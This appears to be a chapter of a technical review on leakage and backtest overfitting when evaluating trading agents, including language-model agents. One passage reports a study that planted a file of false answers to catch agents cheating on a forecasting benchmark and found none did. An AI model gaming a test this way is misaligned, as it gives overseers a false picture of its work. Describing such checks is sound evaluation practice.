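Leakage occurs when information about the test period reaches an agent or its designer before the test. Most real leaks are weaker than the one Gençay planted, so the backtest results look good but still plausible. Leaks can come from how researchers split the data or from the data itself. If an agent is built on a language model, the model's pretraining data may also include text about the test period.

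### Ways to split a price history

The simplest method is one chronological split, such as training on 2015–2022 and testing on 2023–2025. The agent never learns from prices from after the test period, as in real use. But with three years of test data, the Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.6, and those years may all come from one kind of market.

A walk-forward test repeats the chronological split, moving both windows forward each time, as Sood and colleagues did for ten yearly tests. This gives a longer out-of-sample record and lets the agent retrain on recent prices. However, each agent learns from a short window, and the tests still follow the single order in which events happened. (Combinatorial splits recombine the periods into many test sequences.)

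Nguyen, Nguyen and Pham (2026) warn in *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* that a strategy may carry an open position from the training window into the test window, so its first test profits depend on a trade fitted to the training data. Starting each test with only cash avoids this.

K-fold cross-validation is popular in other areas of machine learning because it makes good use of scarce data. The researcher divides the data into K parts, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this until every part has been used for testing. The ordinary version assigns rows to the parts at random. This works for unrelated rows, such as photographs of different animals, but can fail badly for consecutive trading days.

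### Why neighbouring days share an answer

Suppose a model forecasts a stock's return over the next 20 trading days. For Monday 3 March 2025, the outcome covers 4 to 31 March. For 4 March, it covers 5 March to 1 April. These two outcomes share 19 of their 20 daily returns, so their correlation is 0.95 even if daily returns are independent.

The inputs barely change either, since the 60-day average price on 4 March shares 59 of its 60 prices with the average for 3 March. If 3 and 5 March are in the training data and 4 March is in the test, a flexible model can match 4 March to those two days and predict the average of their outcomes. This prediction would have a correlation of about 0.97 with the true outcome even in a market where nothing is predictable.

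When the days are split at random into five parts, with one held out for testing, about 96% of test days have at least one of their two neighbours in the training data, so nearly the whole test is contaminated. A real trader could not use a neighbouring day's outcome this way, because it would not be known yet. The outcome for 5 March, for example, becomes known only on 2 April.

### Purging and an embargo

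Testing on whole blocks of time instead of random days removes most of the leakage, but days near the edges of a test block still overlap with the training data. Purging removes the overlapping days from the training data, and an embargo removes some additional training days after the test block.

Suppose the test block runs from 1 April to 30 June 2025, and the researcher also trains on data from after it, as in K-fold cross-validation. With the same 20-day outcomes and an embargo of ten trading days, the US trading calendar divides as follows.

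| Dates in 2025 | Use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 March | Training | The last outcome ends on 31 March |
| 4–31 March | Purged | These outcomes reach into the test block |
| 1 April–30 June | Test | |
| 1–29 July | Purged | The last test outcome runs until 29 July |
| 30 July–12 August | Embargo | Inputs still reflect prices from the test block |
| From 13 August | Training | |

Researchers have to judge how long an embargo should be. A 60-day average calculated on 13 August still includes prices from June, so a cautious researcher might leave a longer gap. In this example, purging and the embargo remove 50 trading days, a fifth of a year, around a single test block. A chronological or walk-forward test needs only the March purge, because it uses no training data from after the test.

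A reinforcement-learning agent with daily rewards has less training data to purge, since each reward depends on one day's price change. But if one of its inputs is a forecast from a model trained on 20-day outcomes, that model's training data still needs the full 20-day gap from the test period.

Even with purging, K-fold cross-validation does not simulate real trading. An agent trained on 2023–2025 and tested on 2022 has seen how the market developed after the test period, even if it has seen none of the test outcomes. The result can show whether a pattern held in several periods, but not whether anyone could have found it in time to use it.

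### Leaks from scaling, revisions and repeated tests

Researchers usually rescale inputs before training, for example so that each stock's lowest price becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If they take the lowest and highest prices from the whole record, the scaled price contains information about the future. Suppose two stocks both cost $100 when training ends. One has a range of $80 to $200 because it later doubles, so its scaled price is 0.17. The other has a range of $50 to $120 because it later halves, so its scaled price is 0.71. An agent that has learned to buy stocks with low scaled prices will choose the one that doubles. Researchers can prevent this leak by recalculating the range each day from past prices only.

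Revised data cause a similar error. A company might report first-quarter earnings of $1.00 a share in late April and correct the figure to $0.70 in November. Many databases keep only the corrected figure and date it 31 March, the end of the quarter. An agent that reads it on 1 April learns the earnings weeks before the announcement and the correction seven months early. To avoid this, researchers need point-in-time data, which record what was public on each date. A list of only the companies that survive today also contains information from the future and causes survivorship bias.

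A database that stores only the date of a news story can give it to an agent hours before it was published. If a company publishes bad news at 4:30 pm, after the US market has closed, the agent can sell at that day's 4 pm close. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) avoids this error by releasing each headline to its agents at the minute of publication.

The designer can also leak the test result into the agent by changing the reward after a poor test and testing again. Each retest counts as another trial, even if the agent never trains on the test data. Nguyen and colleagues therefore keep a final period unused until all settings are fixed. They set the pass mark in advance and reject any strategy that fails instead of adjusting it.

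Automated research has the same problem on a larger scale. *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* describes a system in which language models propose ways to evaluate strategies. The models receive one of four labels, from "far below" to "far above" a target, instead of the exact Sharpe ratio for the test period. Over 100 rounds, the system can still learn which proposals earn good labels. The paper acknowledges this risk and notes that using feedback only from the training period would remove it.

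### What happened when language-model agents chose their own splits

In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) show how much a random split can distort results on real market data. They work for Everesteer, which runs a platform where language-model agents build forecasting models and bet virtual money on them. The agents in the study wrote and trained ordinary forecasting models, without reinforcement learning, but the designer of a trading agent also has to choose how to split the data.

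Each row of the data covers one futures contract on one day and has 178 inputs. The outcome for day t is the contract's return from day t+2 to day t+21, adjusted for volatility and ranked against the other contracts. Everesteer hid the contracts' names and the dates. It left 41 trading days between the training data and a one-year practice window, more than enough to prevent overlapping outcomes. Another 88 days separated the practice window from four test rounds of about a year each.

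In the main experiment, four Claude models each received ten prompts, ranging from an exact recipe to little more than an instruction to train a high-scoring model. Each model ran each prompt five times, and 184 of the 200 runs produced valid predictions. The score was the average daily rank correlation between predictions and outcomes over the four rounds, where 0 means no skill and 1 means a perfect ranking. Median scores were mostly between 0.10 and 0.135. The researchers also left a file of false answers where a cheating agent would find it, and no run's predictions matched it better than chance.

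Most agents also estimated their own score by setting aside part of the training data. The accuracy of that estimate depended heavily on which days they set aside.

| Days set aside | Runs | Agent's estimate compared with its actual score |
|---|---|---|
| In time order | 115 | Median difference of −0.009 |
| At random | 28 | More than 0.2 too high in 26 runs |

With actual scores near 0.1, an error of 0.2 makes a model look about three times as good as it is. As in the March example, the error arose because neighbouring days had overlapping outcomes and nearly identical inputs. On one prompt that asked for a model made of many decision trees, Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically overstated its score by 0.40, while its median actual score was 0.056. A leaky split rewards memorisation, so it may also have led the agents to choose worse settings. When the prompt told agents to use continuous blocks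 with a gap between them, no estimate was more than 0.049 too high.

On prompts three to nine, Sonnet made this mistake of setting aside random days in 18 of its 35 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in five and Claude Fable 5.1 in none. Several Opus and Fable agents identified the leak and chose a safer split without being told to.

Even a clean split can mislead if the test year is unusual. On the practice window, 96% of the valid runs scored below zero, yet 98% scored above zero in all four later rounds. In further experiments on the platform, models with better practice scores tended to do worse afterwards, with a rank correlation of −0.62 across 361 models. Eight agents responded to a bad practice score by betting on the reverse of their predictions. They lost 24 of those 25 bets, compared with 16 of 714 other bets. Five of the eight had positive results from their own validation data but trusted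 the practice window instead.

Bencsik and colleagues disclose that Everesteer has a commercial interest in the findings, because it built both the platform and the benchmark model that none of the agents beat. They also chose their analyses after seeing the results and relied on each agent's own report of how it validated. The evidence of error from random splits is still convincing, because the error is large and follows directly from the overlap. The practice-window result is a single case, since every run shared the same market history. It shows that one year can be misleading, but not how often.

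### Language models that already know the outcome

A chronological split works only if the agent starts training with no knowledge of later prices. But a language model has already been through pretraining, in which it learns from a huge collection of text that may include news and commentary about the test period. If that text runs to the end of 2024, a backtest on 2023 is not out-of-sample, even if the researcher has carefully separated the price data.

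Reinforcement learning on top of such a model can make the problem worse. Suppose the agent trains on 2021–2022 and one of its first trades is to buy a stock whose rise the model has memorized. The trade gets a high reward, so training strengthens the agent's reliance on memorized outcomes. The model has also memorized outcomes from 2023, so the result of a test on that year looks excellent. It has none from 2026, when the agent may do worse than one that never learned to rely on them.

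Experiments with ordinary supervised training fit this account. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models on news and prices for the 30 Dow Jones stocks from 2020 to 2022. Accuracy on data from the same period rose from 52% to 72% for the first model and from 55% to 77% for the second. On unseen data, the first model's accuracy fell by 22% of its earlier value and the second's by 18%.

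Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?*, tried to keep a language model from relying on its memory of stocks by giving them invented names such as STOCK_0026. The model scored the stocks, and a reinforcement-learning agent trained with PPO used the scores to choose a portfolio. From January to August 2025, the agent had a Sharpe ratio of 1.40, compared with 0.64 for a fund that follows the S&P 500.

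This is weak evidence that the method works. The prompts still gave the real date, and the researchers did not compare disguised names with real ones. They also kept only scores that stayed informative on "holdout" data, and they describe 2025 as a holdout period, so they may have used the test year to choose the agent's inputs. In a longer test that included 2024, the agent's ratio was 0.69 and the fund's was 1.06.

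### Comparing results before and after the cutoff

A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date its pretraining text ends. If an agent's profit depends on the model's memory of that text, the profit should shrink after the cutoff. Li and colleagues tested five published agent designs, all using GPT-4o, which has a cutoff of October 2023. They compared two half-years, one in 2021 and one in 2024, in which the market rose by a similar amount. The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the 2024 period. However, all five agents used the same model in the same two periods, so their results are closer to one observation than to five independent ones.

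*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) also tested models whose pretraining text ended before both test periods. The agents traded five large technology stocks once a month. The table gives returns above buy-and-hold, in percentage points, for most of the models and for a strategy that traded at random.

| Model or strategy | Knowledge cutoff | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
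| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | July 2024 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Medium | January 2020 | +2.4 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Pitinf-Large | January 2020 | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Random trades | None | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

Models whose training data could have included 2021 did far better in that year's test period than in the other, while those with the early cutoff did about equally well in both. But the random strategy, which cannot benefit from leaked data, also fell by 10 points, so part of the decline may come from differences between the two half-years. Five stocks and two short periods are too few to separate the effect of leakage from those differences.

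### Hiding names and dates

Another test gives an agent the same market data with and without real names, so differences between periods can't affect the comparison. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Knowing to Doing* for the 300 large Chinese companies in the CSI 300 index. They gave agents only prices, trading volumes and numbers calculated from them. They tested the agents with real names and dates, with only the names disguised, with only the dates disguised, and with both disguised.

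When StepFun's model Step-3.5-Flash saw real company names, it justified purchases with facts that were not in the data. It called one company a "liquor leader" and mentioned another's large rise on a particular day in October. When both names and dates were disguised, it cited only numbers such as recent returns and volatility. The disguise had a much smaller effect on its median return over ten periods of about 43 trading days.

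| What the agent could see | Real names and dates | Both disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Stock identifiers only | −0.16% | 0.00% |
| A table of selected stocks | −3.61% | −3.76% |
| Any data it chose to look up | −2.11% | −1.83% |

When the agent was given only identifiers, it traded from memory and lost a little if the names were real, but stayed entirely in cash if they were disguised. Memory therefore changed the agent's behaviour but did not make it a profit. This comparison covers only one model, and another might remember more or use its memory better.

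Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, tested agents with company names shown and hidden, both before and after their models' training cutoffs. The agents traded 56 large US stocks just before 598 earnings announcements in 2020, 2022 and 2026. Before the cutoff, an agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash earned an average of 0.33% per announcement when it saw the company's name and 0.01% when it did not. After the cutoff, the agent that saw names lost an average of 0.26%. Memory would produce this pattern, and differences between years can't easily explain it, because the agents traded the same events with and without names. For the other three models that ran on every announcement, seeing names changed the average return by no more than 0.07 percentage points in either period.

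Wang also gave another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, only the company's ticker symbol and the dates. It correctly predicted the stock's direction for 59.2% of about 460 announcements before its cutoff and 53.3% of the 137 afterwards. The first figure is roughly four standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing, so the model had very probably memorized some outcomes. The drop after the cutoff could be chance, because the later sample is small.

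### What disguise cannot remove

How well a disguise works depends on the data. Zhu and colleagues asked ten language models to identify the stock and date behind 200 disguised samples. The best model included the right stock among five guesses only 10.2% of the time. No model identified both the stock and the date, within seven trading days, more than 1.5% of the time.

Economic data are much easier to recognise. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) removed the dates from monthly summaries that included prices, policy settings and headlines. A language model still identified the exact month in 81% of its answers. An agent that receives interest rates, inflation and news may therefore be able to identify the date without being given it. However, further tests in the same study found no sign that recognising the month influenced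 the model's forecasts.

*MemTrial* (2026) reports a possible case of leakage in investing. A language model beat an equal-weighted portfolio by 0.08 percentage points a month before its training cutoff and trailed it by the same amount afterwards. Hiding the dates did not remove the earlier advantage, perhaps because the model could identify the period from its returns. The difference could also be chance, since there were only 21 months of data after the cutoff.

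Hiding a company's identity can remove useful information as well as keep an agent from recalling what happened to the company. News that a shop chain is closing branches means something different if the chain is struggling than if it is growing, and without the company's identity the agent may not be able to tell which is true. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) examines this problem. An agent that does worse when names are hidden may be unable to recall the outcome, may understand the business less well, or both.

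Knowledge of which methods worked is even harder to hide. *OpenFinGym* (2026) withholds the test data and makes agents build forecasting models instead of answering directly, but some of its tasks come from published papers that the agents may have read. Human designers also have the benefit of hindsight. Someone who builds an agent in 2026 and backtests it on 2020 knows about the 2020 crash and may include a volatility measure because of it.

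### Instructions, older models and later data

Telling a model to ignore information from after a given date is not reliable. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports earlier findings that models still recalled economic figures when instructed to respect a historical date. It proposes a statistical test of whether forecasts are more accurate for outcomes that the model is more likely to recall. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) gives models the same economic data with a real or a false date. For May 2021, every model forecast higher economic growth when given the real date. Some of that difference could come from facts already public in May 2021, so the test can't prove that a model used later information.

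Training can reduce leakage further. *TEMPO* (2026) used reinforcement learning to penalise two models for citing facts from after a given date, and the leakage rate fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. This method detects leakage in the model's written reasoning, so it could miss a remembered outcome that influences a trade without appearing in the text.

A more thorough solution is to pretrain a separate model for each cutoff year. *DatedGPT* (2026) does this with about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) per model. The 2020 version gets steadily worse at predicting news headlines from after 2020, as expected if it saw no later text. But each model needs its own pretraining run and learns from far less text than a leading commercial model, so its results may not carry over to the model someone wants to use.

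The remaining option is to test only on data from after the model's training cutoff, but companies don't always publish that date. *LiveOption* (2026) tested eight models on 2025 data. Two had cutoffs before 2025, one had a cutoff during the year, and one had a cutoff after it. The companies behind the other four gave no cutoff. The model's release date is a safer limit, because its training data can't include text written after its release.

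*TradingMoE* (2026) tested a trading system on 2025 cryptocurrency prices with two language models, one released in September 2024 and one released in March 2026 that could have read about 2025. The results differed only modestly, so remembering the test period may matter little for some systems. But the models also differed in other ways, and a single year of prices can't settle the question.

Using only later data also makes the sample much smaller. Six months after a model's release, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1.4, so even the results of an agent with a true ratio of 2 would often be hard to distinguish from luck. Developers may replace the model before enough new prices accumulate, whether for a backtest or a live trial, and the clean test period then starts again from zero.

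## Can the probability of overfitting be measured?

A researcher who can't wait for new prices can still check whether the winner of a search keeps winning when different parts of the same history serve as the test. The probability of backtest overfitting is the estimated chance that the configuration with the best in-sample result falls below the median out-of-sample. It describes the search better than it describes the selected agent, and it can be low for agents that later lose money.

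### Ten splits and four test paths

Combinatorial purged cross-validation, a method from López de Prado, cuts the price history into consecutive blocks and tests on every combination of a fixed number of them. With five blocks and two held out at a time, there are (5 × 4)/2 = 10 splits. In each split, the researcher purges the three training blocks, trains a new agent on what remains and runs it on the other two blocks.

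Each block appears in four of the ten test sets, once with each of the other blocks. The researcher can therefore join the results into four test paths that each cover the whole history. For each part of each path, the table shows which two blocks were left out of the training data of the agent that trades it.

| Path | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 5 |
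| 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 4 | 2 and 5 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 4 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 5 |
| 4 | 1 and 5 | 2 and 5 | 3 and 5 | 4 and 5 | 4 and 5 |

In path 1, for example, an agent trained on blocks 3, 4 and 5 trades blocks 1 and 2, and an agent trained on blocks 2, 4 and 5 trades block 3.

The spread between the four paths, which a walk-forward test can't provide, shows how much the result depends on which data the agent learned from. But all four paths run through the same prices, so if the market rose in block 3, it rises in every path. Four paths over five years are therefore much less informative than 20 years of data. The method also takes a lot of compute, since 50 configurations need 500 training runs.

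In *Backtest Overfitting in the Machine Learning Era*, Arian, Norouzi and Seco (2024) compared ways of splitting data on simulated markets with sudden jumps, changing volatility and regime shifts. Combinatorial purged cross-validation gave a lower probability of backtest overfitting and better deflated Sharpe ratios than the alternatives, and walk-forward testing did worst. K-fold cross-validation performed about the same with and without purging.

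The comparison may somewhat favour the method that scored best. Averaging over many test sets makes strategy rankings more stable, which can lower the measured probability of overfitting even if the chosen strategy is no better. Simulated regimes also tend to recur, so training on later data does less harm in a simulation than in a real market that changes permanently.

### From a table of returns to a probability

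Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, defined the measure and a way to estimate it, which they call combinatorially symmetric cross-validation. Despite the similar name, this procedure trains nothing. It starts from a table of profits and losses with one row for each date and one column for each configuration tried, and then works as follows:

1. Cut the rows into an even number of consecutive blocks, S.
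2. Take half of the blocks as in-sample data and the other half as out-of-sample data. Repeat the remaining steps for every possible choice.
3. Find the configuration with the best in-sample performance, measured by the Sharpe ratio or something else.
4. Rank all N configurations by out-of-sample performance, from 1 for the worst to N for the best, and note the winner's rank r.
5. Calculate the relative rank ω = r/(N + 1) and its logit, λ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)).
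6. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of all splits in which λ is below zero.

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. It is zero when the winner ranks at the median, negative below it and positive above it. Only the sign affects the probability, but a plot of all the logits also shows how far the winners tend to fall. Dividing by N + 1 instead of N keeps ω below 1, so the logarithm stays finite.

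Four blocks give 6 splits, 14 give 3,432 and 16 give 12,870. Bailey and colleagues consider 16 blocks reasonable in most cases. With four years of daily data, each of the 16 blocks covers a quarter of a year, which is long enough to keep most short-term patterns intact.

"In-sample" here means the data used to choose among finished configurations, not the data used to train them. The table should therefore contain returns from periods the agents did not train on. Otherwise, memorisation makes the search look reliable. In the coin-flip market, an agent that has memorised 90% of the days will beat one that has memorised 60% in almost any half of the training year. The measured probability of overfitting would be close to zero, although both agents are worthless.

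### An example worked by hand

Suppose a researcher has tried four configurations and has their returns for four quarters, in percent.

| Configuration | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 9 | −3 | −2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 |

Treating each quarter as a block gives six splits. To keep the arithmetic simple, performance here is the sum of the two quarterly returns.

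| In-sample quarters | Winner and its return | Its out-of-sample return | Out-of-sample rank | ω | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1, Q2 | B, 6 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.41 |
| Q1, Q3 | B, 7 | −1 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| Q1, Q4 | B, 11 | −5 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| Q2, Q3 | A, 5 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| Q2, Q4 | A, 6 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| Q3, Q4 | A, 5 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.41 |

Three of the six logits are negative, so the estimated probability of overfitting is 50%. Configuration B had one exceptional result in the first quarter, so it wins whenever that quarter is in-sample and then does badly out of sample. Configuration A has the highest total over the full year, 10, so a researcher using all the data would choose it. The 50% describes the procedure of picking the best of these four configurations from half a year of data, not the chance that A will fail.

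Bailey and colleagues also report how often the winner loses money out-of-sample, which happens in two of the six splits here. They plot the winner's in-sample result against its out-of-sample result and expect a downward slope in most practical cases. Part of that slope comes from arithmetic, as it did for the shifted random walks. B's two halves always add up to 6, so a better in-sample half means a worse out-of-sample half.

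### What worthless strategies score

If none of the configurations has any merit, the in-sample winner's rank on the other half is random, and the probability of overfitting averages about 50%. Bailey and colleagues applied the measure to their 8,800 monthly calendar rules. On random prices, the best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and the probability was 55%. They then created a second price series with a real effect by raising the average return on the first five days of each month by a quarter of a standard deviation. The best rule's Sharpe ratio was not much higher, at 1.54, but the probability fell to 13%.

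This shows that the measure adds information. It also shows that the customary cut-off, which Bailey and colleagues give as 5%, is strict, because the search that found a real effect would have failed it.

Another set of simulations used 100 strategies, of which at most one had any merit. The table gives the estimated probability of overfitting for different Sharpe ratios of that strategy.

| Annual Sharpe ratio of the one good strategy | 1,000 days of data | 2,000 days of data |
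|---|---|---|
| 0 (none is good) | About 100% | About 100% |
| 1 | 70–80% | 40–50% |
| 2 | 10–20% | 0–4% |

The first row exceeds the 50% figure for worthless strategies because the researchers again forced every worthless series to average exactly zero over its full length, so a series that gains in one half must lose in the other. This also raises the figures in the other rows, but their direction is still informative. With four years of data, a search can include a strategy with a true ratio of 1 and still usually pick a different one.

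### Overlapping splits

*Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (Koshiyama and Firoozye, 2019) makes two criticisms of the procedure. One is that it does not really preserve the order of events. Of the 12,870 splits of 16 blocks, only one has all the in-sample data before all the out-of-sample data. Suppose a pattern was profitable in the first half of the history and then vanished. Most splits put some of the profitable blocks on each side, so a strategy built on the pattern can perform best in-sample and rank high out-of-sample, which keeps the estimated probability of overfitting low even though the strategy no longer works.

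They also object that the out-of-sample sets overlap heavily, which makes the results correlated and distorts standard errors. Bailey and colleagues calculate a standard error of less than 0.0045 for 16 blocks, using a formula that treats the splits as independent. A case with two worthless configurations shows that the true uncertainty can be far larger.

Let D be the difference between the two configurations' total returns over the whole history. In any split, the in-sample difference x and the out-of-sample difference y add up to D. The in-sample winner loses out-of-sample when x and y have opposite signs, which happens exactly when x − y is larger than D in absolute value. Across the splits, x − y varies around zero about as much as D would vary by chance from one history to another. So the share of splits in which the winner loses is approximately the p-value of an ordinary test for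 a difference between the two configurations.

When there is no real difference, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The estimated probability of overfitting therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.29 and falls below 10% one time in ten by chance. Such a low estimate would be much rarer with 50 unrelated configurations, but 50 settings that amount to two styles of trading behave much like two configurations.

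### Poor configurations lower the number

The measure also depends on which failed configurations the researcher includes. Suppose the table in the worked example also included four configurations that lose at least 5% every quarter. They would never rank first in-sample, so A and B would be chosen in the same splits as before, with the same returns. But B would now rank fifth or sixth from the bottom out of eight, instead of last or second to last out of four. Every logit would be positive, and the probability of overfitting would drop from 50% to zero.

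Bailey and colleagues warn against this, and equally against leaving out real trials that failed. They would include every configuration that was reasonable to try, but only the final result of a search in which each attempt builds on the last. These rules leave room for judgement. For instance, a very low learning rate may be a fair attempt or an obvious failure, depending on how long the agent trains.

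### The cryptocurrency experiment

Gort and colleagues used the probability of overfitting to decide which reinforcement-learning agents to trust. They trained on 87 days of prices for ten cryptocurrencies, from 2 February to 30 April 2022, and tested on the 58 days from 1 May to 27 June, when the market crashed twice.

For each algorithm, they tried 50 of the 2,700 possible combinations of six hyperparameters. Fifty randomly chosen combinations have a 92% chance of including at least one of the best 5%. They divided the training data into five blocks of about 17 days, trained each combination on every possible set of three blocks (ten in all), and tested it each time on the other two. They then retrained the combination with the best average result on all 87 days.

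They calculated the probability of overfitting from 14 blocks and rejected any agent with a probability of 10% or more. They applied this test to PPO, TD3 and SAC agents. For comparison, they also applied it to two PPO agents chosen by more common methods, one using a walk-forward split with a single validation period and the other using K-fold cross-validation with five parts.

| Strategy | Estimated probability of overfitting | Decision | Return in the test |
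|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, combinatorial splits | 8.0% | Accepted | −35.0% |
| PPO, K-fold | 7.9% | Accepted | −55.5% |
| TD3 | 9.6% | Accepted | −59.1% |
| PPO, walk-forward | 17.5% | Rejected | −49.4% |
| SAC | 21.3% | Rejected | −59.5% |
| Equal weighting | | | −47.8% |
| S&P index of cryptocurrencies | | | −50.8% |

Only one agent's results clearly support Gort and colleagues' conclusion that the less overfitted agents earned higher returns than the more overfitted ones and the benchmarks. The other two accepted agents lost more than both equal weighting and the rejected walk-forward agent. The two accepted PPO agents had almost the same probability of overfitting, but their returns differed by more than 20 percentage points. Across the five agents, the rank correlation between a low probability of overfitting and a high return is 0.5, and about 22% of random orderings would give a correlation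 at least that high.

Even the best agent's smaller loss is not clear evidence of skill. Its returns were about half as volatile as the equal-weighted portfolio's, which suggests it held fewer coins or held them less of the time. An investor who split half the money equally among the ten coins and kept the rest in cash would have lost only about 24%. With 58 days of data, the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is about 2.5, so the test could hardly have distinguished good agents from bad ones.

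The test also used information from the future. All the agents sold every coin when an index of cryptocurrency volatility passed a threshold, and resumed trading when it fell back. Gort and colleagues set the threshold at 90.1, the index's average during the two crashes of 6–12 May and 9–15 June. Both crashes were inside the test period, so nobody could have known this number on 1 May. The benchmarks had no such rule. A fairer comparison would set the threshold from the training data and apply the same rule to the equal-weighted portfolio.

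### How the probabilities were calculated

The probabilities are uncertain because the calculation departs from the original method, which requires each row of the table to represent one period. Gort and colleagues average each configuration's results over its ten validation sets, position by position. The first row, for example, averages the first result from the set made of blocks 1 and 2 with the first result from the set made of blocks 4 and 5, although the two are more than seven weeks apart.

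As a result, the first half of the averaged record mixes blocks 1 to 4, and the second half mixes blocks 2 to 5. When the researchers divide this record into in-sample and out-of-sample parts, returns from the same days can appear in both. That makes the in-sample winner more likely to keep its rank, so the probabilities for the three agents with combinatorial splits are probably too low. The walk-forward agent's figure comes from a single validation period, which avoids this mixing. Part of the gap between 17.5% and 8.0% may therefore come from the calculation rather than the agents.

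The table also contains cumulative returns, whereas Bailey and colleagues use the profit or loss in each period. A gain on the first day therefore raises every later row. The researchers don't describe converting the figures back before ranking the configurations. Unless they did, the cumulative figures further lower the estimated probabilities of overfitting.

Weak configurations may have had the same effect. The learning rates varied 6,000-fold, from 0.000005 to 0.03, and each training run lasted only 30,000 to 60,000 steps, or two to four passes through three blocks. An agent with the lowest rate would probably have learned very little. The agents also had little time to memorise prices, so choosing a lucky configuration was probably a bigger danger than memorisation.

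Gort and colleagues describe their 10% limit as the chance of rejecting an agent that is not overfitted. But the estimated probability of overfitting is not a p-value for that hypothesis, so a 10% limit doesn't guarantee a 10% error rate. The usual 5% limit would have rejected all five agents. Still, the paper reports the number of trials and the results of the rejected agents, which many studies leave out, so readers can check the conclusion.

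### What a low or high probability means

A low probability means that the configurations ranked in roughly the same order across different parts of one price history. A probability near 50% means that picking the in-sample winner worked about as well as picking a configuration at random. The probability does not measure how much money the winner will make.

For example, if one configuration loses 1% every quarter and all the others lose 5%, it wins every split and the probability is zero. Conversely, if 50 configurations all have a true Sharpe ratio of 2 and differ only by chance, the probability averages about 50%, although any of them would be worth using. Checking the winner's out-of-sample returns as well as its rank distinguishes these cases.

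Like the deflated Sharpe ratio, the probability of overfitting can't reveal errors in the backtest, since an agent that sees tomorrow's prices will perform best in every split. It also can't account for a regime that is missing from the data. If all 87 days come from one kind of market, both sides of every split come from that kind of market too.

Using the probability of overfitting to guide the search makes the estimate less reliable. Suppose a researcher tries ten sets of configurations and keeps the one with the lowest probability. That figure is the lowest of ten noisy estimates, so it needs the same kind of correction as the best of ten Sharpe ratios. Bailey and colleagues call guiding the search this way a gross misuse of their method.

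A newer approach, described in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026), tests the whole research process, including training, by running it on artificial data in which nothing is predictable. The process fails if it produces statistically significant walk-forward results. For a trading agent, this would mean repeating the training, tuning and selection on random prices, such as those of the coin-flip market. A process that regularly finds profitable agents there has a leak or is selecting lucky results, even if its probability of backtest overfitting on real prices is low.

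## What does testing across many periods and assets add?

Tests on other periods can show how an agent behaves in conditions that one price history lacks, such as a crash. For example, *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning trader whose validation period, 2023 and 2024, included a 289% rise in Bitcoin. In the test period, which began in August 2025, Bitcoin fell by 34%. An agent that simply held Bitcoin would have done very well in validation and then lost a third of its money in the test. Tests on other assets can show whether the agent learned something about markets or only about the few stocks it trained on.

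### Why luck rarely repeats

Suppose a researcher tests 100 independent, worthless strategies on four years of prices for one asset. The standard error of each Sharpe ratio is 0.5, so each strategy has about a one in 44 chance of a ratio above 1, and two or three will probably exceed 1. Suppose the researcher also requires a ratio above 1 on a second asset that moves independently of the first. A worthless strategy passes both tests about one time in 1,900, so the chance that at least one of the 100 passes both is about 5%.

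This protection depends on the assets being different. If a strategy's luck on the second asset has a correlation of 0.9 with its luck on the first, more than half of the strategies that pass the first test will also pass the second.

A good strategy doesn't have to succeed in every test, though. One with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 falls behind cash in about one year out of six, so it has only an 18% chance of beating cash ten years in a row.

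### How many independent assets a test contains

Suppose an agent's profits on each of N assets have variance σ², and every pair of assets has a correlation of r. The variance of the average profit is then

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

With n independent assets it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of assets:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Medo, Yeung and Zhang (2008) derived this formula for portfolios in *How to quantify the influence of correlations on investment diversification*. As N grows, n levels off near 1/r.

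| Average correlation | 20 assets count as | 500 assets count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 14 | 46 | 50 |

The 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index had an average correlation of 0.322 between April 2004 and December 2007, so they were equivalent to about 2.9 independent stocks. Medo and colleagues found that this effective number falls further during financial crises, when investors most need diversification.

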